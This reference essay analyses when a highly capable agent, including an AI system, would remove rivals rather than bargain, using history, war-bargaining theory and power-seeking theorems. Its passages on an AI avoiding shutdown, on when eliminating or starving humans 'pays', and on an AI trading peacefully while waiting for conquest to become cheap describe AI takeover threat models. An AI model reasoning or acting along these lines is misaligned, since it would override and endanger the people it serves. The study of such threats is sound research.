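# How highly capable agents could concentrate power by removing their rivals, and whether the cost of doing so makes the result unstable

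## The argument and the costs it depends on

Power becomes concentrated when one person, organisation or state comes to control decisions that many once influenced. Historians and political scientists have long studied this in empires and dictatorships, and economists in monopolies. A newer literature, most of it about artificial intelligence, considers the extreme case of an actor so much more capable than everyone else that it could remove its rivals and rule alone. Whether such an actor would do so, and whether its rule would last, depends on the cost of removing the rivals and the cost of doing without them afterwards.

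The state of Qin came close to this between 230 and 221 BCE, when it conquered the six other states fighting over the Chinese heartland. According to The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008), Qin used bribery and deception to break up the alliances against it, and its commanders massacred defeated soldiers so that the losing states could not recover. The First Emperor then killed extended royal families, moved noble and wealthy families to the capital, and ruled the conquered territories directly, with collective punishment, pervasive surveillance and garrison settlements on the frontier. He also collected the defeated states' bronze weapons and recast them as bells and giant statues. The dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, fifteen years after the last conquest.

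Despotism, which chroniclers of the succeeding Han dynasty blamed for Qin's fall, is too simple an explanation, since Han criminal law followed the harsh Qin code and the Han lasted some four centuries. The American Interest cites the cost of Qin's further expansion, north into the Ordos and south into Guangdong and Guangxi, as a contributing cause. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui lists classical Greece, the ancient Middle East, ancient India and the classical Maya as other systems of states in which domination triumphed, and criticises theorists of international relations for treating Europe, where it failed, as the norm.

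### Five premises

In general form, the argument runs as follows.

1. One agent has a large lead in capability over everyone else.
2. Other power centres constrain it. A power centre is a person, organisation or state that can block or resist another's plans with resources of its own.
3. The agent prefers removing these power centres to bargaining with them.
4. It can run what they used to run at an acceptable cost.
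5. The resulting position is self-sustaining: it produces the means and motives for its own continuation, without new luck or outside help.

To "neutralise" a rival power centre means to end its ability to resist. An agent can do this by killing the rival, absorbing it, buying it off, or making it dependent or irrelevant.

Qin was ahead of its rivals and chose to remove them, but it lacked an affordable way to govern the resulting empire, or a way to make it last. The two failures are hard to tell apart because one leads to the other. Later dynasties that overspent on conquest made the peasants pay for it, and the peasants rebelled.

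Recent writing on AI has a similar structure with fewer parts. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) sets three conditions for an extreme case: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched. The definition does not separately include the cost of control or the agent's choice between removing rivals and bargaining with them. Either could stop the process halfway, and there is a good deal of older research on both in economics and political science. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) questions the last condition. Concentration alone does not show that the result would be catastrophic or permanent, so anyone who predicts either has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

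### Power and its four sources

The standard definition of power comes from the sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a translation from his *Economy and Society*. Power is the probability that an actor will be "in a position to carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. On this definition, an agent can become more powerful without growing, by weakening whoever resists it.

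Weber distinguished power from imperative control (*Herrschaft*), the probability that a given group of people will obey a specific command. An agent that has crushed all opposition has power but may have nobody to carry out its orders. Weber argued that ruling any considerable number of people normally requires a staff, and that a staff that obeys only for material advantage makes for a relatively unstable arrangement. Rulers therefore also rely on custom, personal attachment, ideals and, above all, a belief in their legitimacy. He allowed one exception: where the ruler and his armed followers share an obvious interest and the subjects are helpless, the regime can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards the subjects, though it still needs some hold on the followers.

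In *The Sources of Social Power*, the British-American sociologist Michael Mann sorts power into four kinds according to its source. Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Economic power comes from producing and distributing goods, military power from organised lethal violence, and political power from regulating a territory centrally. Ralph Schroeder, in the *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Mann, calls the separation of military from political power contentious. Coups are a good reason to keep the distinction, because they show that an army can control most of the armed force in a country that somebody else administers.

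A rival that has lost one source of power may fight on with another, so neutralising it takes more than winning a war. Qin acted against three of the four sources by destroying armies and confiscating weapons, uprooting wealthy families, and replacing local government with its own. The fourth, ideology, came later, when the Han Emperor Wu made a much altered Confucianism the official doctrine of a state that still ran largely on Qin's methods.

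Mann also draws a distinction that bears on cost, between despotic power, which is power over society, and infrastructural power, which is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions. In Schroeder's summary, pre-modern empires had much despotic power and little infrastructural power, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had both, and today's bureaucratic democracies have little despotic power and a great deal of infrastructural power. Removing rivals gives an agent despotic power, but does not guarantee the infrastructural power it needs to run what the rivals ran.

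Mann also distinguished distributive power, which A holds at B's expense, from collective power, the joint power over third parties or nature that people can increase by cooperating. He took the idea of collective power from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. An agent that neutralises a productive rival gains distributive power but may lose collective power, because some of what the rival produced depended on its independence.

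### Direct control, delegation and power sharing

An agent can deal with rivals or subordinates through direct control, delegation or power sharing. Under direct control, it makes detailed decisions centrally, and subordinates only carry out orders. Under delegation, it gives subordinates discretion to decide on its behalf. Under power sharing, other centres of power remain independent, and the agent deals with them through trade, treaties or law.

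Delegation means the centre does not have to know everything, but it creates an agency cost, which is the loss caused by differences between a subordinate's aims or information and the centre's. Delegation can also create new rivals. Qin, for example, began as a fief of the Zhou dynasty, whose order it eventually replaced.

Delegation and power sharing are easy to confuse because both can involve offices, titles and money. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, distinguish them by enforcement. A ruler shares power only by giving up enough of it that going back on the deal would be costly. Public-sector jobs for citizens in Saudi Arabia do not meet this condition. The citizens receive a share of the oil wealth but gain no means of punishing a government that stops paying, so Meng and colleagues classify the arrangement as a pure transfer of spoils. Allowing a rebel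 group to keep its weapons after a civil war does meet the condition, but rulers hesitate to do it because the rebels can use the weapons to attack as well as to defend their share. A ruler who keeps all the weapons faces a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot be held to it once it grows stronger.

### Who the agent may be

The agent in the argument may be a ruler, a small group, a company, a state or an AI system. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence, points out that the competing agents in Bostrom's work already include human beings, governments, emulated brains and computers. It also objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way. The same problem applies to the "large lead" in the premises above, which has no agreed unit.

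The weakest premise depends on the kind of agent. Rulers rely on staff and eventually die. Companies operate under the law of a state that has an army. States contain rival centres of power, such as generals, ministries and courts, so treating a state as a single agent ignores part of the problem. For an AI system, the doubtful premise may be that it would prefer to remove its rivals. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, restates Bostrom's view that limited appetites, confusion, poor coordination and other things that keep human organisations from seizing everything would restrain an AI less. Wu replies that an AI with many different objectives might find that controlling the world serves them poorly. This is possible, but it depends on the objectives, and Wu gives no reason to expect harmless ones.

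*Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, focuses mainly on small groups that control AI systems inside a company or a government. Large undertakings have so far needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of such enterprises have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable, but a group with an AI workforce could avoid having to do this. The first project to automate AI research might gain a lead over the rest, because its AI systems would speed up the research that improves them. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that power is now far less concentrated than this, with no country earning more than a quarter of world output and no company earning as much as 1%. It also acknowledges that the feedback from automated research may be weak, allowing laggards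 to catch up, and that the leaders of a coup in even the most powerful country would still be far from making every important decision in the world.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

Two of Bostrom's terms recur in this literature. The older is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The essay is based on remarks he first published in 2002, and it appeared in a journal in 2006. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

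The concept of a singleton is wider than dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, and a universal, self-enforcing moral code. A singleton can contain many different independent agents with conflicting goals, as long as none of them can overrule the highest authority. The argument about removing rivals describes one route to one kind of singleton, so evidence that some singleton is likely would not show that this route is likely.

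Bostrom recognized that creating a singleton by force could be expensive and dangerous in a world where opponents have significant powers, and that some types of singleton would carry extra layers of bureaucracy and the resulting inefficiency. But he warned against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid as a large human bureaucracy. He didn't put a figure on either cost, and left open whether the gains from coordination would exceed them. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and that surveillance and other security technologies might make one "perpetually stable".

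A "decisive strategic advantage", a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead in technology and other things large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more specifically as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by one's opponents. Bostrom's definition might allow for a very costly conquest, such as one in which the winning state loses half its cities, but the second would exclude that state because it has no effective countermeasure to its enemies' missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a leader in AI is unlikely to gain such an advantage, partly because progress may come in steps too small for any one to be decisive, and partly because well-resourced rivals could steal the leader's models.

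An agent with a decisive strategic advantage is able to remove its rivals. Whether it gains by doing so is a separate matter.

### When seizing control pays

The calculation below is this reference's own illustration. Its numbers have no empirical basis and only show which quantities matter and how strongly. It uses two costs. The acquisition cost, K, is the one-time cost of neutralising rivals, including whatever the agent destroys in doing so. The holding cost, h, is the yearly cost of keeping control, including surveillance, rewards for loyalty and output lost to bad decisions. Some of that lost output comes from the loyalty–competence trade-off, a ruler's choice between able subordinates who could overthrow the ruler and weaker ones who are safer.

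Let V be the yearly value of sole control before holding costs, and S the yearly value to the agent of sharing power. Let r be the discount rate, which measures how much less the agent values income next year than income now, and q the hazard rate, the chance in a given year that the regime falls. Seizing sole control pays if

(V − h)/(r + q) − K > S/r.

The right-hand side is the present value of a permanent income of S a year. On the left, the income is V − h a year and may stop. A constant risk of losing an income reduces its present value just as a higher discount rate would, so q is added to r. (In continuous time, the left-hand fraction is the integral of (V − h)e^(−(r+q)t) over all future t.) The agent incurs K at the start.

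Take V = 100, K = 200, r = 0.05 and S = 40 throughout.

| Case | h | q | Value of seizing control | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 0.02 | 800 | 800 |
| Cheaper control | 10 | 0.02 | 1,086 | 800 |
| Less secure control | 30 | 0.05 | 500 | 800 |
| Free but less secure control | 0 | 0.05 | 800 | 800 |
| Control that lasts fifteen years on average | 30 | 0.067 | 400 | 800 |

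In the starting case, the agent is indifferent between seizing sole control and sharing, although sole control yields two and a half times as much a year before costs. Cutting the holding cost from 30 to 10 makes seizure clearly better than sharing. If the holding cost stays at 30 and the yearly risk of overthrow rises from 2% to 5%, seizure becomes worse than sharing. At that level of risk, sole control would only match sharing even with no holding cost. A regime expected to last as long as Qin's did would be worth half as much as sharing.

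Rearranging the formula gives the highest holding cost at which removing rivals is still worthwhile, V − (r + q)(K + S/r). With these numbers, each additional percentage point of yearly overthrow risk lowers this limit by 10. In practice the holding cost and the risk are linked, because a ruler can spend more on security to reduce the risk. A secret police that costs 10 a year is worth having only if it cuts the yearly risk by more than one percentage point.

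K includes only what the agent itself loses. Most of the harm from Qin's conquests fell on the soldiers it killed and the families it uprooted, and K leaves out that harm unless it made the conquered lands poorer or more rebellious. An agent that can shift losses onto others will find seizure attractive in cases where the world as a whole loses heavily. K also matters only before the agent incurs these losses. Afterward, they no longer count in its choice between keeping control and giving it up.

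The formula treats the attempt as certain to succeed. If it fails one time in five, and failure leaves the agent with nothing, the value of seizure in the starting case drops from 800 to 600. The model also sets the value of being overthrown at zero, which is too low for a ruler who can retire abroad with a fortune and too high for one whose successors would kill the whole family.

The most important assumption is that sharing is safe. Meng and colleagues give good reason to doubt it, since a partner strong enough to enforce a deal may be strong enough to overthrow the ruler. If sharing carried a 2% yearly risk of losing everything, as sole control does, its value would fall from 800 to about 571, and the agent in the starting case would seize power. The assumption matters even more for a patient agent, because a small yearly risk of overthrow adds up over a long future. At a discount rate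 of 1%, safe sharing is worth 4,000 and seizure about 2,133. If sharing also carried the 2% risk, it would be worth only about 1,333, and the agent would do better to seize power. A very patient agent, as an AI system might be, would therefore care less about yearly income than about which arrangement was less likely to end in its removal.

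## Why an agent might remove its rivals instead of bargaining

The calculation above held the value of sharing power constant at 40 a year. Rivals who expected to be destroyed would offer more than that. Because conflict destroys valuable things, they could usually find an offer that left everyone better off than a fight would. Anyone who predicts that a highly capable agent will remove its rivals has to explain why it would reject such an offer.

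### Why a bargain should exist

The political scientist James Fearon set out this objection in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two sides dispute 100 units, each has an even chance of winning a fight in which the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each of them 10. Each side then expects 40 from a fight on average, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. If one side is stronger, the range of such divisions shifts in its favor but does not disappear. A side with a 90% chance of victory expects 80 from a fight and its opponent expects nothing, so both would gain from a division that gives the stronger side 90. In general, if side A wins with probability p, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is the combined cost of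 fighting.

On this reasoning, a lead in capability explains why the leader gets most of what is in dispute, but not why it removes anyone.

The argument assumes that whoever chooses war also suffers its losses. Fearon set aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he thought such cases very important in practice. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) models one such case, in which a faction governs a state and keeps most of its income, and a military victory would make the faction more likely to stay in office. The faction may then choose war even where peace would leave the country richer, because it prefers a larger share of a smaller total.

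Supreme power also looks like a prize that nobody can divide. Fearon doubted that indivisibility explains many wars, since the parties can usually add money or other issues to the deal, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts among families. Powell argues that if two sides would fight over an indivisible prize, both would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds of winning as the war, because they would avoid the losses of fighting. The obstacle to such a deal is that the loser would still have an army and no reason to accept the result.

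Secrecy can also prevent a bargain. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence, but in Fearon's account it could not use it in the negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. A state with a secret lead in cyberweapons would have a similar difficulty, because demonstrating a weapon would show the other side what to repair.

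Powell thinks such explanations fit some cases badly. After a few years of civil war, both sides know each other's strength, yet many such wars continue. In 1939 Britain became readier to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

### When power is shifting

Powell and Fearon both emphasize the commitment problem. Suppose the two sides will divide the 100 units next year, and one of them is gaining strength. Each would win a fight today with probability 0.5, but next year the declining side's chance will be only 0.2. A fight still reduces each side's payoff by 10.

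| | Value of fighting now | Value of fighting next year | Share in a peaceful division next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining side | 40 | 10 | 10 to 30 |
| Rising side | 40 | 70 | 70 to 90 |

Suppose a rising side and a declining side are dividing 100 units. Next year the rising side will be able to secure 70 by force, so it will concede at most 30. The declining side can get 40 by fighting now, so it attacks. Both sides would be better off than in this war if the rising side promised the declining side 45 next year and kept its word, but it would break the promise because it could get 70 by fighting and only 55 by keeping it.

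Fearon argues that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and that it may do so even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later. Neither side has misread the other's motives. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. In his reading, fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders willing to risk a general war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

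The rising side can foresee the attack. It expects 40 from war, whereas a year of peace would have brought it at least 70, so it has a reason to disarm its rival before the rival attacks. If it could do this by surprise and without a battle, it would gain up to 60, the difference between the whole prize and the 40 it expects from war. The declining side can foresee this too, which gives it a reason to attack even sooner.

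Self-restraint might prevent the war with smaller losses. If the rising side limited its growth so that its rival's chance next year was 0.35, it could credibly concede up to 45, and the rival would no longer gain by attacking now. European states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this old diplomatic practice as a form of such restraint. Restraint works only if the rival can verify it, which is easier with territory than with software.

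Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what is left of the total after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. In the example, the shift is worth 30 and the surplus is 20. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because the same decline from 0.5 to 0.2, spread over many years, might not exceed the surplus in any one year.

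The example overstates the danger in one respect, because the whole prize arrives after the shift. Usually the rising side has something to hand over at once. Suppose the two sides divide an income of 1 a year. Let δ be the value today of one unit next year, B the value of the whole stream of income, and M what the rising side will be able to secure by fighting next year. The most it can credibly offer its rival now is

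1 + δ(B − M),

that is, all of this year's income and whatever it could not take by force later.

Suppose the odds are the same, but war permanently destroys a fifth of the income. If δ is 0.9, the income stream is worth 10. The declining side can secure 4 by fighting, and the best credible offer is 4.24, so a peaceful deal exists. If δ is 0.95, the stream is worth 20. The declining side can then secure 8 by fighting but can be credibly offered at most 7.84, so it fights. The more patient pair goes to war because a single year's income matters less to them relative to a permanent change in strength.

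A large advantage to striking first has a similar effect even when neither side is growing. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate. If fighting costs each side 10 units, and striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of victory by more than 20 percentage points, then however the 100 units are divided, at least one side expects to gain by attacking. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since a side that waits gives the other the chance to strike first.

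*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### The cost of guarding against a rival

Powell describes another mechanism that needs no shift in power. Most models of war include the cost of fighting but not the cost of maintaining armies. A state that leaves its rival in place has to pay for deterrence every year, and it may prefer to fight once and stop paying. If two very patient states spend a quarter of their combined income on deterring each other, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that income, at least one of them does better by attacking.

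In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of indefinite deterrence might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He added that the government might have to ask whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. The United States chose to keep paying for deterrence.

An agent that removes its rivals no longer has to deter them, but it must police the people they used to govern. Removing them therefore saves resources only if controlling unarmed subjects takes fewer resources than deterring armed neighbours.

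### Do agents with almost any goal seek power?

These models all assume that each side wants as much of the prize as it can get. History makes this a fair starting assumption for rulers and states, but applying it to an AI system requires a separate argument. The usual argument is that power is useful for nearly any goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted these drives. For example, a chess program would play better with more computing power and could not play if someone switched it off. Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate aims because these would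 help them achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations.

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, and the pattern of rewards represents its goal. They define a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged across many possible goals.

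A small example shows how the proofs work. An agent can either enter shutdown, a state it can never leave, or go to a junction from which it can reach any one of three other permanent states. A patient agent should accept shutdown only if shutdown has the highest reward of the four. This is true for a quarter of the ways of assigning four different rewards to these states, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. The theorems extend this result to larger environments with a suitable symmetry. They apply when one action keeps open all the options that another does, or an equivalent copy of them, plus others. For at least half of the ways of reassigning the rewards, a sufficiently patient agent then does at least as well by keeping the larger set of options open.

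The theorems count possible goals but do not show that training is equally likely to produce each one. They also cover only optimal agents that can see their whole environment, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The largest gap for this argument is that they model a single agent. Other people can appear only as features of the environment, so the theorems do not compare removing a rival with trading with it. A rival's resistance removes some of the agent's options, but the rival also adds options by producing things the agent could not easily make.

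In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that most of the aims on Bostrom's list do not follow from arbitrary goals. He finds that rationality biases an agent with randomly selected desires towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or allow more choices later. He finds no comparable bias towards acquiring resources or towards survival as such. The bias towards having more choices later resembles Turner's result, so much of the disagreement is about how much follows from such a bias. If taking over the world is one plan among thousands, a bias could double its probability and still leave it very small.

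In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad, another philosopher, denies a later step in the argument. In his view, even if power would be useful to almost any agent, it does not follow that the agent would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Nearly everyone could use more money, but few people rob banks. This reply is weakest for an agent far stronger than everyone else. The risk of prison deters many potential robbers, but such an agent might face no similar risk. It would then hold back only if its goals gave it a reason to, or if it gained more from other people's cooperation than from taking their resources.

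Neither reply refutes a narrower argument. Developers train AI systems to complete long, open-ended tasks, and money, computing power and freedom from interruption are useful for such tasks. Because developers do not pick goals at random, a theorem about all possible goals cannot settle whether these systems seek power. Answering that requires evidence about how particular systems behave.

### Contracts as a way to keep the peace

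In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) assume that AI systems and humans have conflicting goals and ask what law could make peace the better choice. The AI systems they consider are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals humans do not want, and moderately powerful, so a war with humanity would be risky for both sides. Under present law an AI system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will, and the state would back the owner if the system resisted. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game, with the humans' payoff first in each cell.

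| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans do not attack | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An "attack" includes shutting down or retraining the AI, as well as violence. So both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

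Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would help on its own. Humans would lose whatever the AI gained from it, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it when that became convenient. They propose instead letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and would leave both parties better off.

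In the model, each side earns 3 from each exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges it has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a surprise attack. The gunslingers had no such alternative, because neither was worth more to the other alive than dead.

The calculation ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just raise the number of exchanges required. That is true only if discounting is light. An endless series of payments of 3 is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the value now of the next payment relative to the present one. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Daily exchanges easily meet this condition, since income a year away can then be worth as little as about 80% of income now. With one exchange a year, no ordinary discount rate would meet it. Peace therefore depends on how much the parties gain from trade each year. At a 5% discount rate, they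 need to gain about 250 a year to outweigh a prize of 5,000. The model also keeps that prize constant, although years of trade would enrich a partner and make it more tempting to rob.

Even when trade is profitable, two sides may still attack each other, because attacking is the best reply if each expects the other to attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. If lasting trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should keep the peace only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will. At 6,000 the required confidence falls to 50%, and at 10,000 to about 17%. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate in such a game. Salib and Goldstein are less sure, because each side may doubt the other's payoffs or rationality. They recommend granting the rights early, while doing so still requires a sacrifice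 and is therefore a believable sign of good intentions.

Some evidence from humans suggests that trade reduces conflict. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But trade protects a productive minority only if whoever could rob it would also bear the loss. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. Portugal's commerce suffered, but the Inquisition kept the proceeds.

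### When one side can do without trade

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if humans have nothing to offer. They think this may be a long way off, mainly because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers if its own computing time was worth more elsewhere.

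Whether an AI would remove humans or bargain with them depends on what it is short of. If it is short of chips, humans are useful to it, since they do not need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, humans compete with it, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Even where comparative advantage holds, it guarantees only that trade brings some gain, which may be less than the gain from taking the partner's resources. Let g be what the AI gains each year from trading with humans, and u the yearly value to it of the land, energy and materials they use. K and r are the acquisition cost and the discount rate, as before, except that K now includes the risk of defeat. Removal pays when u/r − K exceeds g/r, or

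u − g > rK.

Suppose, for illustration, that K is 1,000 and r is 5%, so the right-hand side is 50. If u is 60 and g is 40, the AI does better by leaving humans alone. If machines take over most of the work and g falls to 5, it does better by removing them. The same is true if g stays at 40 but better weapons reduce K to 300. Salib and Goldstein argue that a more capable AI would often gain more from trade, because its own time would be more valuable. Such an AI would probably also find more valuable uses for everyone else's resources, so u could rise along with g.

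The prospect of this change can undermine cooperation before it happens, because cooperation in the repeated game requires that neither side can foresee a last round. If humans can estimate when the AI will stop needing them, they become the declining side in Powell's model, with a reason to attack while they still can. The AI has a reason to trade peacefully until K has fallen far enough, so humans could not tell from years of profitable trade whether it meant to keep the peace or was waiting for K to fall. Salib and Goldstein say that mutually beneficial rights avoid the problem of shifting power, but this holds only while the rising side expects to keep needing the other.

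Salib and Goldstein's proposed safeguards mostly work by keeping g or K high. To preserve gains from trade, governments could slow AI progress in the kinds of work where people still have an advantage. To keep conquest difficult or damaging for an AI, the law could make its rights conditional on not building up the means to harm humans, and could deny it any right to improve or copy itself freely. They also suggest an emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack, which would harm an AI far more than it would harm most people. The model treats humanity as a single player, so it leaves out the possibility that weaker parties combine against the strongest, or that some humans help the AI win.

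## How a lead in capability could become dominance over other states and companies

In their models, Fearon and Powell set each side's chance of winning a war by assumption. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, instead made the outcome depend on how much effort each side puts into fighting and how decisive an advantage in effort is. That decisiveness largely determines whether an agent that is ahead of its rivals can also overpower them.

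### When a lead grows by itself

Two sides divide their resources between production and fighting, with no authority above them. If F1 and F2 are their fighting efforts, the first side wins this share of whatever they are contesting:

F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive superiority is.

| m | Share with twice the rival's effort | Share with ten times the rival's effort |
|---|---|---|
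| 0.5 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.9% |

An advantage may compound because a side can put what it wins into the next round of fighting. Suppose both sides always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, and each round raises the ratio of their resources to the power m. If one side starts with twice as much as the other and m is 0.5, its lead shrinks to 1.41 times after one round and 1.19 times after two. If m is 1, the lead stays the same. If m is 3, the lead grows to 8 times and then to 512 times. Over enough rounds, even a modest lead becomes dominance if m is above 1, while the weaker side catches up if m is below 1.

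By anarchy Hirshleifer meant an arrangement where no higher authority restrains the contenders, who hold whatever resources they can capture and protect. He found that it lasts only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns (a low enough m) and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy or to a formless state in which nobody holds on to resources.

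The two conditions are connected, because a higher m also makes rivals fight harder. In the simplest version of the model, two equal sides each spend m/(2 − m) of their resources on fighting, which is a third when m is 0.5 and 82% when m is 0.9. A poor state could therefore become unable to support itself while m is still well below 1.

### Which technologies make superiority decisive

AI can make a side's effort more effective, which raises F without changing m. A technology changes m when it changes how much an advantage is worth. Missile defences that could stop a weaker state's whole arsenal, or sensors that could find every hidden submarine, would raise m. Secure nuclear forces lower m, because a state with a few dozen warheads that are certain to survive an attack can deter a state with thousands.

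Cyberweapons are harder to classify. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. But an advantage for attackers is not the same as a high m. If attacking is easy for everyone, a weak state can hurt a strong one, including the leader. By late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed their falling cost largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. Attack tools that anyone can get reduce the value of being ahead, although they add to the temptation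 to strike first that Fearon and Powell described.

A lead in capability would be much more decisive if the leader's models alone could find serious software flaws and everyone else learned of them by being attacked. Patching works against this because it also protects weaker states and companies. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology firms were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Dominance in this field therefore depends a good deal on who gets the best models first and how long they have them to themselves.

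### What a few months' lead is worth

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and that their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. Cotra worries that once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, a lead of the same few months could mean a very large gap in capability.

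The same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability when progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that growth in computing power, better training algorithms and improvements made after training together have the same effect as increasing the computing power behind the best models more than 30-fold a year. By rough arithmetic, a three-month lead at that rate gives the leader about 2.3 times as much effective computing power. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same three months would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, or a factor of nearly 5,000. By the same measure, the step from GPT-2, which was barely coherent, to GPT-4 was a factor of about ten million, so the leader would be a little over half of that step ahead, counting in powers of ten.

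The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and Cotra says that much depends on how fast this period turns out to be. The follower also speeds up. It reaches the leader's current capability three months later, and if progress then slows because experiments or chips run short, the gap shrinks again. To become dominant, the leader has to act while it is still far stronger than anyone else, for example by buying up most of the world's AI chips, sabotaging the followers or building weapons.

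Recent tests of hacking ability give an idea of how much can change in a few months. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reported on a simulated company network that it had designed to be hard to break into. Earlier test networks contained a weak route that the institute had planted for models to find, and this one did not. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The institute had spent five months building the network, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical cost of breaking in:

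| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

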